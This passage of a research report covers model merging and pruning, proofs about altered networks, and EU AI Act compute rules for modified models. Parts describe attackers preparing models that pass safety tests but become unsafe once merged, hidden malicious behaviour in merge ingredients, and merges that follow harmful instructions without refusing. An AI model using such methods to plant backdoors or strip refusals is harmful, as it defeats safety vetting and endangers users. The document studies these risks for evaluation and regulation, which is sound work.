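$$\sum_k w_k\lVert \delta-\delta_k\rVert^2 \;+\; a\,\lVert P\delta\rVert^2 \;+\; b\,\big[\max(0,\,A_{\min}-A(\delta))\big]^2.$$

The first term pulls the merge towards the specialists. The second penalizes movement in the directions, picked out by $P$, in which small changes most affect the model's behaviour on safety prompts. (The actual method also weights the distances by how sensitive the model is to each change.) Suppose there are just two directions, only the first matters for safety, and a specialist lies at (2, 2). With a penalty of $4\delta_1^2$, the method minimizes $(\delta_1-2)^2 + 4\delta_1^2$ in the first direction,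 which gives $\delta_1 = 0.4$. The merge therefore moves only a little in the safety-related direction, but it moves the full distance of 2 in the second, which has no penalty.

The third term penalises a merged model if its alignment score $A$ falls below a set minimum. This score measures how clearly the model's internal states separate safe from unsafe prompts. If the aligned model scores 0.90 and the minimum is 95 per cent of that, the penalty applies below 0.855. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the merged model will reach the minimum.

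The toxicity rate of 8.3 per cent is much lower than with plain averaging or with two earlier safety-aware methods, which had rates of 11.8 and 10.5 per cent. Leaving out the second term raised it to 14.7 per cent, and leaving out the third raised it to 13.9, so both seem to contribute. In the other four families the rate averaged 8.9 per cent, compared with 23.4 for plain averaging. However, 8.3 per cent is still about a third higher than the anchor's 6.1, so a vetting that approved the anchor for its low toxicity would not cover even this merge. Toxicity is also different from refusal, since a model can politely explain how to do something dangerous, and it can lower its toxicity rate by refusing harmless questions.

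### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Some developers merge models to make them safer. They train one model to be helpful, another to be honest and a third to be harmless, then combine them. The usual alternative is to mix the three kinds of training data and train a single model. Yang, Jin and colleagues compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing data, and concluded that merging generally gave a better balance of the three qualities. Their own method improved on data mixing by 2 to 5 per cent and on earlier merging methods by 1 to 3 per cent. They also found that unhelpful, unusually large weight changes accumulated as they merged more models, from three up to twelve, and that filtering these out improved the result.

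These gains are modest, and a better balance between three qualities can still hide a loss in one of them. Refusals are better assessed by looking at harmful and harmless prompts separately, as Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) did in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*. They made two "patches", which are essentially task vectors, one from training a model away from harmful answers and the other from training that made it refuse less. The two patches conflict when merged directly, so the researchers kept only part of each and concentrated on weights that were important for one patch but not for the other.

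| Llama 2 7B Chat | Successful jailbreaks on new requests (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) | General skills (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 21.0 | 8.0 | 40.4 |
| Trained away from harmful answers only | 10.0 | 35.2 | 39.0 |
| Both patches merged | 7.5 | 3.3 | 40.4 |

The merge improved both kinds of refusal at once, which is rare among such alterations. Pruning tended to lower both refusal rates or raise both. However, the merge required a purpose-built method. Zhao and colleagues report that standard merging methods, including averaging, task arithmetic and TIES, did not resolve the conflict between the two patches well.

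Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, show most clearly what standard merging methods do with two safety-related skills. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to grade medical prompts on a four-step scale of harmfulness and another to refuse jailbreaks, then merged the two in equal shares.

| Model (per cent) | Prompts graded correctly | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
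| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 0.3 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| Grading version | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Refusing version | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 |

The plain average graded 12.7 per cent of prompts correctly and refused 81.1 per cent of jailbreaks. If behaviour averaged the way weights do, those figures would have been about 39 and 44 per cent. Guessing among four grades would be right about 25 per cent of the time, so the merged model had effectively lost its ability to grade prompts.

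The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, but the refusing version's changes were four to five times larger in every layer, partly because it had trained on about 29 times as much data. Averaging halves both sets of changes, which may leave the refusing version's changes large enough to make the merged model refuse, but the other version's too small to make it grade prompts. TIES favours large changes by design, and it chose the refusing version's direction in 73.5 per cent of the cases where the two conflicted.

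Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing version on the same number of examples as the grading version and merged again. With three of the four methods, grading accuracy still did not exceed 10.5 per cent. The fourth, DARE with TIES, had kept refusals best in the first run, at 85.3 per cent, but now kept them worst, at 29.2 per cent, even though the refusing version on its own still refused 77.0 per cent. The experiment covers only one small model and one pair of skills, but it shows that a method that preserves refusals in one merge may not preserve them in the next.

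### Merging an assistant back towards its base

People also merge a model with an earlier version of itself. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) did this with safety-trained models that had lost some of their safety when fine-tuned for a task. Averaging the weights from before and after that fine-tuning moved the models back towards the version with intact refusals. This recovered much of the lost safety and also improved performance on the task.

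*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, from October 2025, goes back a stage further and merges an instruction-tuned model with its pretrained base, which has never learned to refuse. The aim was to correct the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70 per cent. Instruction tuning raised Gemma 3 12B's calibration error on MMLU-Pro from 0.02 to 0.53, where 0 would be perfect. Merging brought the error down again, and the merged model was often more accurate than either original model.

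| Gemma 3 12B, share of the tuned model | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Instruction following (%) | Toxicity test (higher is safer) | Hazardous knowledge (lower is safer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

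The row for 0.9 should worry anyone who merges models. With only a tenth of the base mixed in, instruction following fell by less than a point, but the toxicity score fell by 28 points, about two thirds of the way to the base's score. Qwen2.5 7B's toxicity score fell below its base's. The tuned version scored 82.8, the base 60.3 and the merge with a tenth of the base 58.1. The toxicity test may be too coarse to distinguish between some models, since Gemma's base and its three nearest merges all scored exactly 43.2. But the skill scores showed no sign of a drop of this kind.

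The researchers nonetheless claim that any such merge is inherently at least as safe as the base, arguing that the base is already public. Read literally, the claim conflicts with their own results. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on the toxicity test, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On hazardous knowledge, all nine Gemma merges and most of the Qwen merges scored above both parents. The differences are small and reported without margins of error, so they don't show that the merges were meaningfully more dangerous. But they fit the study's main finding. If merging makes a model more accurate than either parent on general knowledge, it could easily do the same for hazardous knowledge.

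The claim also has no mathematical justification. A network's layers feed into one another, so their weights multiply. Suppose a harmful output has strength $a \times b$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights in successive layers. The base model has $a = 0$ and $b = 4$, and the tuned model has $a = 4$ and $b = 0$, so the strength is zero in both. Their average has $a = 2$ and $b = 2$, so its strength is 4.

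Something like this could happen in a real model. A base model may know how to do something dangerous but follow instructions poorly, while the tuned model follows instructions but refuses dangerous requests. A merge of the two might follow instructions without refusing, which would make it more useful to a malicious person than either parent. The Gemma merge with a tenth of the base followed 76.2 per cent of instructions, compared with 19.4 per cent for the base, but lost much of its toxicity score. These results fit that pattern, although neither safety test measured whether the model would help with a harmful request.

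A weaker version of the argument is sounder. If the base model is public, anyone can download it and fine-tune it to follow instructions without refusing, so publishing a merge may add little to what malicious people can already do. But that doesn't show whether the merge is fit to talk to a company's customers. The researchers themselves urge people to run thorough safety tests on any merge before using it.

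### Whether vetting every ingredient vets the merge

A merged model can fail a test that all its ingredients passed. The swapped-units example proves this for networks in general, and Choudhary and colleagues' results show that it can happen even when the ingredients share a common ancestor. Merging by DARE with TIES produced a model that refused more harmless prompts than either ingredient. If a company had set a limit of 27 per cent for such refusals, both ingredients would have passed and the merge would have narrowly failed.

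It is especially unsafe to assume that a merged model lacks an ability because the original models lacked it. Akiba and colleagues merged a Japanese language model with one specialized in mathematics, and the result was very good at mathematics problems in Japanese, which neither original could do well. A merged model might likewise combine one model's dangerous knowledge with another's skill at carrying out long tasks. If neither original had both, an evaluator could truthfully have reported that neither was dangerous.

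*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed that an attacker can prepare models that each pass safety tests but become unsafe once merged. But Song and Zheng cite work in which averaging removed hidden malicious behaviour from a model because the other models diluted it. So test results for the separate models don't show whether a bad property will spread or disappear when they are merged.

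Vetting the ingredient models is still worthwhile, because an unsafe ingredient is the best-documented cause of an unsafe merge. Facts about their training data also carry over, as they do when layers are repeated, because merging adds no new text. If the ingredients are all closely related and refuse reliably, it is reasonable to expect the merge to refuse plainly harmful requests too. Running a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts through the merge would be a quick way to check this.

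No one could run those checks in advance for every possible merge. Five models can form 26 groups of two or more, and each group can be merged in any proportions and by several methods. The developer who chooses the final recipe is therefore the first person who can vet the result.

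## Reusing a mathematical proof after the network is changed

When an engineer changes the weights of a small network, anything a verifier has proved about its outputs may no longer be true. But the verifier can save intermediate results from the old proof, which can make it quicker to prove the same thing about the altered network.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof about a network $f$ shows that for every input $x$ in a region $X$, the output $f(x)$ has some property $Q$. For example, $X$ might contain every version of one picture of a handwritten digit in which each pixel is up to 3 shades lighter or darker, and $Q$ might be that the correct digit still gets the highest score. With 784 pixels and 7 shades for each, there are $7^{784}$ versions, too many to test one by one.

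A verifier covers all the possible inputs at once by working with intervals. In an example from *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022), a neuron computes $5x_1 + 5x_2$, then replaces any negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. Suppose $x_1$ lies between 0 and 0.1, and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.4. The sum is at least 5 × 0 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 and at most 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.5. A second neuron computes $5x_1 - 5x_2$, which lies between −2 and −1, so its output after ReLU is always 0. The verifier does this for every neuron in a layer, then uses the resulting intervals as inputs to the next layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, the label cannot change.

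The intervals are often wider than the true range. Consider relu(2x) − relu(x) for x between −1 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the verifier bounds the difference between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, which the verifier can establish by splitting the problem in two. If x is negative, both terms are 0. Otherwise, the difference is 2x − x = x, which lies between 0 and 1. This method, called branch and bound, can eventually settle any such question about a ReLU network, but with $n$ neurons there may be up to $2^n$ cases.

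### Saving boxes from the middle of the network

FANC, a program Ugare and colleagues built in 2022, saves "templates" from the proof about the parent. A template is a box of values at a middle layer, and the verifier has shown that every point in the box leads to the correct label. In the example, the box runs from 0.5 to 3.5 for the first neuron's sum and from −2 to 1 for the second's.

Suppose an engineer changes the first neuron's sum to $4x_1 + 5x_2$. FANC first checks that the later layers of the altered network still give every point in the box the correct label. It then calculates the new intervals only as far as the middle layer. The first neuron's sum now lies between 1.5 and 2.4, which is inside the box, so the proof is complete. FANC saves computation by using the same box for many proofs. For instance, proving that no change to a single 2 × 2 patch alters a small picture's label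 takes 729 proofs, one for each patch.

Either check can fail. For example, if the second neuron's sum becomes $5x_1 - 6x_2$, it can fall to −2.4, which is outside the box. To help prevent this, FANC widens the boxes slightly before checking them. If an interval still doesn't fit, FANC continues to the last layer as an ordinary verifier would. It therefore never accepts a property just because the parent had it, and it proves at least as many properties as the ordinary verifier.

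The researchers tested FANC on four image classifiers with 1,400 to 8,960 neurons. They altered the networks by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization) or by setting the smallest weights to zero (pruning). On the quantized networks, between 28 and 85 per cent of the boxes passed their check. Verification was up to 4.1 times faster after quantization, with a median of 1.55, and up to 2.8 times faster after pruning, with a median of 1.48. These figures exclude the time needed to make the boxes. When that time is included, verifying a parent and one quantized version together was at best 2.35 times faster, and in one case slightly slower.

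The results for one of the smaller classifiers show where reuse stops working.

| Weights set to zero | Largest relative change in a layer's output | Verification from scratch (seconds) | With saved boxes (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 31.7 | 11.3 |
| 50% | 7% | 29.8 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 10% | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| 70% | 16% | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| 90% | 62% | 27.4 | 27.7 |

An engineer can compute the second column from sample pictures in almost no time, and so estimate in advance whether the boxes will help. The method also works only if something can be proved about the parent network. Ugare and colleagues used only networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs, because verification of ordinary networks mostly failed even before any alteration.

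### Saving the list of cases

FANC can fail to prove a true property, in which case it reports only that the answer is unknown. A second program, IVAN, uses branch and bound, so with enough time it either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes how IVAN saves the tree of cases into which the verifier split the parent network's problem.

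A case might be "neuron 1 is positive and neuron 4 is not". Together the cases cover every input, whatever the weights are, because each neuron is either positive or not. IVAN can therefore start with the parent's final list of cases, but it has to prove each one again with the new weights. If a proof fails, IVAN splits that case further. It also drops splits that contributed little to the parent's proof and prioritizes those that helped most. In a small example, verifying the altered network from scratch takes nine interval calculations. Starting from the parent's final cases takes five, and dropping an unhelpful split reduces this to three.

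The networks had 300 to 9,508 neurons, and the main alteration was again quantization. IVAN was 2.4 times faster on average than starting from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times faster for ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speedup, but proofs that were already quick became slightly slower. When the researchers randomly changed every weight by 2 per cent, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times faster. At 10 per cent, it was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five networks.

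They also proved that in one situation the old cases are certain to work. Suppose only the last layer changes, the property is that one output stays above zero, and the parent's proof left a margin $m$. If the vector entering the last layer is never longer than $\eta$, and the weight changes have total size $\delta$ (the square root of the sum of their squares), the output moves by at most $\delta\eta$. The proof therefore survives if

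$$\delta \le \frac{m}{\eta}.$$

With a margin of 6 and a vector no longer than 10, any change of size 0.6 or less is safe. This limit is useful when developers fine-tune only the last layer, but it does not cover changes elsewhere in the network.

Both programs require the altered network to have the same architecture as its parent. A merged model does, so the programs could in principle be used on it, but the experiments did not include merging. Fine-tuned parents may also differ too much for the saved results to help.

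Most of these proofs take seconds or minutes to produce from scratch, so someone who alters a small network once could verify it again. Reuse is more useful to a developer with many versions or thousands of properties to check.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Instead of proving the property again, a verifier can prove that the altered network $f'$ stays close to the parent:

$$|f'(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

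Subtracting one network's output interval from the other's gives very poor bounds on the difference between them. Take $f(x) = 2.1x$ and $f'(x) = 2x$, with x between −1 and 1. The true difference is never more than 0.1, but the separate intervals run from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, and subtracting them allows a difference of up to 4.1. This happens because the subtraction does not account for both networks receiving the same x. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, found that two leading verifiers could not prove that a network was equal to itself, and one was still running after several hours.

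Their own program, ReluDiff, goes through both networks together and keeps an interval for the difference at each neuron. If input $i$ to a neuron has the value $x_i$ in the parent and already differs by $d_i$, and its weight changes from $w_i$ to $w'_i$, the difference in the neuron's sum is

$$\sum_i \big[\,w'_i\,d_i + (w'_i - w_i)\,x_i\,\big].$$

In one ReluDiff example, a neuron in the first layer computes $1.9x_1 - 2.1x_2$, and rounding changes this to $2x_1 - 2x_2$. The input $x_1$ lies between 4 and 6, and $x_2$ lies between 1 and 5. Both weights rise by 0.1, so the neuron's output rises by $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Computing each version's output interval separately and then subtracting would give a range of −11.3 to 12.9. ReLU can shrink the difference to as little as zero but never increase it, so ReluDiff passes an interval from 0 to 1.1 to the next layer.

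If the final interval is too wide, ReluDiff tests sample inputs to see whether any breaks the limit. If none does, it splits the range of the input that most affects the difference and repeats the calculation on each part.

Paulsen and colleagues rounded the weights of 49 networks from 32 bits to 16. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved 745 of 842 properties, while the two other tools tested each proved at most 413. ReluDiff was also often 10 to 100 times faster. It did less well on the largest network, which had 4,096 neurons, proving only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could vary by 3 shades.

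A proof about the parent carries over to a slightly different network only if it leaves some margin. Suppose the correct label leads every other label by at least 5 points throughout the region, and no score changes by more than 2. In the worst case, the correct score falls by 2 and a rival's rises by 2, so the lead is still at least 1. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives the general rule that the label is safe if the lead exceeds twice the largest change in any score. The paper applies this rule in the opposite direction. It verifies a pruned network, which is easier, and then transfers the result to the original.

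### Removed neurons and added layers

Deleting a neuron leaves ReluDiff with nothing to compare to the matching neuron in the parent network. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, solve this by replacing the deleted neuron with a dummy neuron that always outputs zero. The two networks then have the same shape and can be compared.

*SimCert* proves only that the two networks stay close for at least a stated share of inputs, rather than for all of them. This is more informative than a plain failure, because it distinguishes a network that deviates on 0.5 per cent of inputs from one that deviates on 10 per cent. But it offers little protection against an attacker, who would look for the exceptions. The guaranteed share can also be far below the true one. In one of the paper's examples, the bounds on the difference imply that at least 78 per cent of inputs are within the tolerance, but the paper's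 method guarantees only 23.6 per cent and an older method 13.9 per cent.

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) extends the reuse of old proofs to networks with deleted neurons. The program looks for the smallest set of conditions that rules out a violation. Suppose the parent cannot violate the property when neurons 1, 2 and 3 are all inactive. If neuron 1 being inactive is enough to rule out a violation, the program saves only that condition. It then checks whether the condition still rules out a violation in the compressed network. If so, it can skip every case in which neuron 1 is inactive. Li and Li report large time savings in tests on ACAS Xu and handwritten digits.

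Saved results need no such check if the network has not changed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses them directly when a later question about the same network is a narrower version of an earlier one, which makes verification up to 1.9 times faster. But Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that saving boxes in the usual way can slow verification down, even on an unchanged network. Their program leaves the boxes out when they are unlikely to help.

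Reusing a proof is harder when layers are added, repeated or deleted. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) notes that ReluDiff's approach requires two networks of equal depth, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a more precise successor that still requires both networks to have the same structure. Nobody appears to have published a method for reusing a proof after layers are added, except where the added layers leave the network's function exactly unchanged and no new proof is needed. In a network with residual connections, a verifier could perhaps treat a deleted layer as one that outputs zero. But the two networks would then differ by the layer's entire contribution instead of a rounding error, and the bounds would probably be too wide to be useful.

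### Why large language models are out of reach

ReluDiff left 78 of 100 properties unsettled for the largest network in its experiments, which has about 4 million weights. Llama 3.1 8B has about 2,000 times as many. Better hardware alone will not close this gap, because proving that two networks stay within a given distance is coNP-complete. Every known method for such problems takes exponentially longer in the worst case as the network grows.

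Transformers are also harder to bound than the networks in these experiments, because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The closest work on compressed transformers is *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026), which gives machine-checked limits on the error from compressing individual weight matrices. These limits cover only the linear parts of the model, so they don't provide a limit on how much the model's answers can change.

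Even a verifier that could handle a large language model would need a precise property to prove. For ACAS Xu, the property is an inequality between five scores. Honesty has no such formula. A formula for honesty would have to specify, for every possible conversation, what the model takes to be true, which sentences assert something, and when leaving something out is misleading.

Refusal looks easier to define, but a proof would still need a mathematical description of which requests are harmful and which answers count as refusals. If it used a list of refusal phrases, as Dhoka and colleagues did for scoring, it would guarantee only that the answer contains one of those phrases, and the model could still go on to give the harmful answer.

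## When the rules treat an altered model as a new one

Nobody can prove that an altered language model behaves like the original, so regulators need simpler ways to decide when an alteration should bring new duties. The European Union has addressed this in the most detail. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market under their own name. Under the Act, modifying such a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when whoever modifies it becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose a way to decide.

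The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

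### Who makes the change

If a developer alters its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model. It defines a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pretraining run and including everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says more bluntly that the developer's own later work never creates a new model.

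Mistral AI cut its Ministral 3 models from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1, so the 3-billion-parameter version might legally be a late stage of the larger model if the rule is taken literally. Mistral doesn't seem to read the rule that way, since it published a separate summary of training content for the 3-billion-parameter model. It could argue that distillation on a trillion or more tokens amounts to a new pretraining run.

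Different rules apply when someone else makes the change. Under section 3.2 of the guidelines, that person becomes the provider of the altered model only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, for example through help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The Commission uses training compute as an indication of a significant change. The person probably counts as a provider if the alteration took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

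The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the compute threshold almost as the whole test. It says that developers who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one third of the original model's training compute. Under the guidelines themselves, a developer could still become a provider through a merge that used no training but made a model far more capable. Anyone planning such a merge can't be sure which reading a court would accept.

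### A worked example

For ordinary dense language models, the guidelines estimate training compute with the formula

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token and four more to work out how the weights should change.

Suppose a parent has 7 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 8 trillion tokens:

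$$C = 6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (8\times10^{12}) = 3.36\times10^{23}$$

A third of that is $1.12\times10^{23}$ operations. Another company now enlarges the model to 10.7 billion parameters by depth up-scaling, as Upstage did with SOLAR, and continues the pretraining. It reaches the line after

$$D' = \frac{1.12\times10^{23}}{6 \times (10.7\times10^{9})} \approx 1.74\times10^{12}$$

tokens, or about 1.7 trillion. Copying the layers costs nothing under this measure. If the company copied them and released the model without further training, it would have used no training compute at all, and the same goes for plain averaging of weights.

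For a parent with $P$ parameters and an altered model with $P'$, the limit on further training is

$$D' = \frac{D}{3}\cdot\frac{P}{P'}.$$

A smaller altered model can be trained on more text before it reaches the threshold. If an outside company cut a 24-billion-parameter model down to 3 billion, it could train the result on 2.7 times as many tokens as the parent was trained on. Yet removing seven eighths of a model is far more likely to change its behaviour than removing a small part. The Commission made the threshold relative to treat large and small models equally, since training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. That reasoning assumes the altered model is about the same size as its parent, which is not true after heavy pruning.

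Many developers don't publish how much text they trained on. If the person altering the model can't know or estimate the parent's compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a parent with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. In the example, the company would then reach the threshold after about 0.5 trillion tokens instead of 1.7 trillion. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, so someone slightly over the threshold could honestly report a figure below it.

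Most alterations don't come close. The shares below use the same formula and the developers' published figures for the parents' training text.

| Alteration by an outside party | Parent's training | Later training | Share of parent's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA Pro | 7B parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.3B parameters, 80 billion tokens | At most 5% |
| NVIDIA's 4.5B model, cut from Llama 3.1 8B | 8B parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 94 billion tokens, plus 100 billion to prepare the teacher | About 1% |
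| Qwen2.5 1.5B, pruned and healed | 1.5B parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 1 million tokens | Less than 0.00001% |
| RYS-XLarge, or any plain merge | Any | None | 0 |

The Qwen row is the most worrying, because one healed version refused only about half as many unsafe prompts as its parent. That alteration used less than a millionth of the rule's compute threshold.

The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that an alteration on this scale can be expected to change the model significantly. That is plausible, but smaller alterations may do so too. The Commission concedes that few alterations currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Its FAQ presents the high threshold as a benefit because most developers can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. The rule therefore determines who must complete the paperwork, but staying under one third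 doesn't show whether the parent model's safety test results still apply.

### Compute inherited from other models

The Act also uses compute to identify the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. Annex A.1 of the guidelines explains what counts toward that total, but merging and pruning both make it harder to decide what to include.

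If somebody builds a model by merging or starting from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts towards the total. If two unrelated models each took $6\times10^{24}$ operations to train, the model made by averaging their weights has a total of $1.2\times10^{25}$ and falls under the presumption, even though averaging unrelated networks usually produces a useless model.

The more common case is a merge of two fine-tuned versions of one base model. Suppose the base took $6\times10^{24}$ operations and each round of fine-tuning took $10^{23}$. If the shared pretraining counts once, the merged model's total is $6.2\times10^{24}$, which is below the threshold. If it counts twice, the total is $1.22\times10^{25}$, which is above it. The annex doesn't address this, but counting it once makes more sense because the computation only happened once.

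It is also unclear whether compute inherited from another model counts towards the one-third test. For a parent with systemic risk, the annex defines training compute as the cumulative total, which includes the compute behind merged weights. Merging in a second model that took as much compute to train as the parent requires almost no new compute, but the alteration arguably used as much as the parent's training did. For smaller parents, the definition covers only compute that directly updates the weights, so a merge contributes zero.

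The rules are more lenient on distillation. The compute used to train the teacher model does not count towards the student's total. (The annex calls the teacher the "parent model", a term that usually means a model somebody alters.) The compute used to generate the teacher's text for the student does count if the text isn't publicly available, even if the developer discards it. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

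A pruned model retrained by distillation from its parent falls under both clauses, because the parent supplies the weights and acts as the teacher. If training the parent took $9\times10^{24}$ operations and the distillation took $2\times10^{24}$, the total is $1.1\times10^{25}$ under the clause on reused weights, which is above the threshold, but $2\times10^{24}$ under the clause on teachers alone, which is well below it.

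On the most natural reading, the parent's compute counts once, because its weights are in the new model, and using it as the teacher adds nothing. But the annex never mentions pruning, and it applies the exclusion "whether or not" the teacher is the same model as the one under assessment, which gives a developer some basis to argue for the lower figure. A student of the same size that started from random weights would clearly have the lower total, even if it were just as capable.

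Removing parts from a model never lowers its compute total. If a model loses half its layers, all its parent's compute still counts, although the smaller model may be much weaker. Its provider can try to rebut the presumption with benchmark scores showing that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission won't accept safeguards, such as a high refusal rate, as a reason to drop the classification.

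### What a new provider has to do

For most models, crossing the one-third threshold gives the new provider few duties. It must document the alteration, adopt a copyright policy for any new training data and publish a summary of that data. If it releases the altered model free of charge under an open-source licence, with weights and other details public, it does not have to document the alteration.

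None of this requires a safety test. The up-scaled model in the example would have used about $4.5\times10^{23}$ operations in total when it reached the threshold for a new model, less than a twentieth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Its makers could become providers of a new model without checking whether it refuses harmful requests.

If the parent model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the altered model does too, and the new provider's duties are much heavier. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, then evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The guidelines explain that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how an alteration this large would change the risk. This seems to imply that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller alterations, including most of the pruning and merging that outsiders do.

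### "Similarly safe or safer"

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. It asks them to complete a full risk assessment before they release a model and to send the AI Office a report on it. They don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

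The code also reduces the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The developer must know enough about the reference model's architecture, behaviour and safeguards, and the code assumes this knowledge if the model is the developer's own. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

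For a given risk, such as help with cyberattacks, the developer then compares the new model with the reference:

- It must not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- There must be no known difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen.

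A developer whose model passes doesn't have to give outside researchers free access for monitoring or publish a summary of its report. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the updates that the code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models.

An altered model can score lower on benchmarks and still pose a higher risk. Deleting layers usually lowers scores, which makes the benchmark condition easy to meet. But the four small assistants that Dhoka and colleagues pruned also refused far fewer unsafe prompts, and an Ouro model gave real help with more harmful requests when it made fewer passes through its layers.

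The code's other wording addresses this problem. It gives fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety mitigation. A fall in refusals as large as Qwen's is therefore a difference in safety mitigations, and if it could foreseeably raise the risk materially, the pruned model fails the test however low its scores are. The test is weaker because it counts only "known" differences, and a developer who has not measured refusals knows of none. But that developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has risen, which is hard to claim now that several groups have published refusal losses after pruning.

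Low scores may not last, either, since healing can quickly restore a skill such as tool use. The code's approach to capability testing includes elicitation, which means trying to bring out the full range of abilities a model could probably attain. The code doesn't mention healing, but a short healing run before the benchmarks would be a sensible way to elicit a pruned model's abilities.

Samwald and colleagues also require safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. For a model with public weights, these attacks should include pruning and merging, since any user can do both. The original developer would then have to test some altered versions, even though other people will make them.

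### When a developer must update its report

The Commission treats a model altered by its own developer as the same model, but the code still requires the developer to update its existing report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example is a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, through further post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use. If the developer made the change deliberately and plans to release the altered model, it must first finish the update and a new full assessment.

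This covers more alterations than the compute threshold does. Repeating layers involves no training, but it increases the computation for each token, so it arguably counts as more computation at the time of use. A merged or pruned model qualifies if its behaviour has changed materially, regardless of how much computation was used to make it.

Developers must also state in the report the foreseeable conditions under which their case would fail. These could include particular alterations. For example, a developer could say that the refusal results don't apply once anyone removes a layer. If the developer published that part, an outsider with the weights would know which results to measure again.

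### Measuring the change in behaviour

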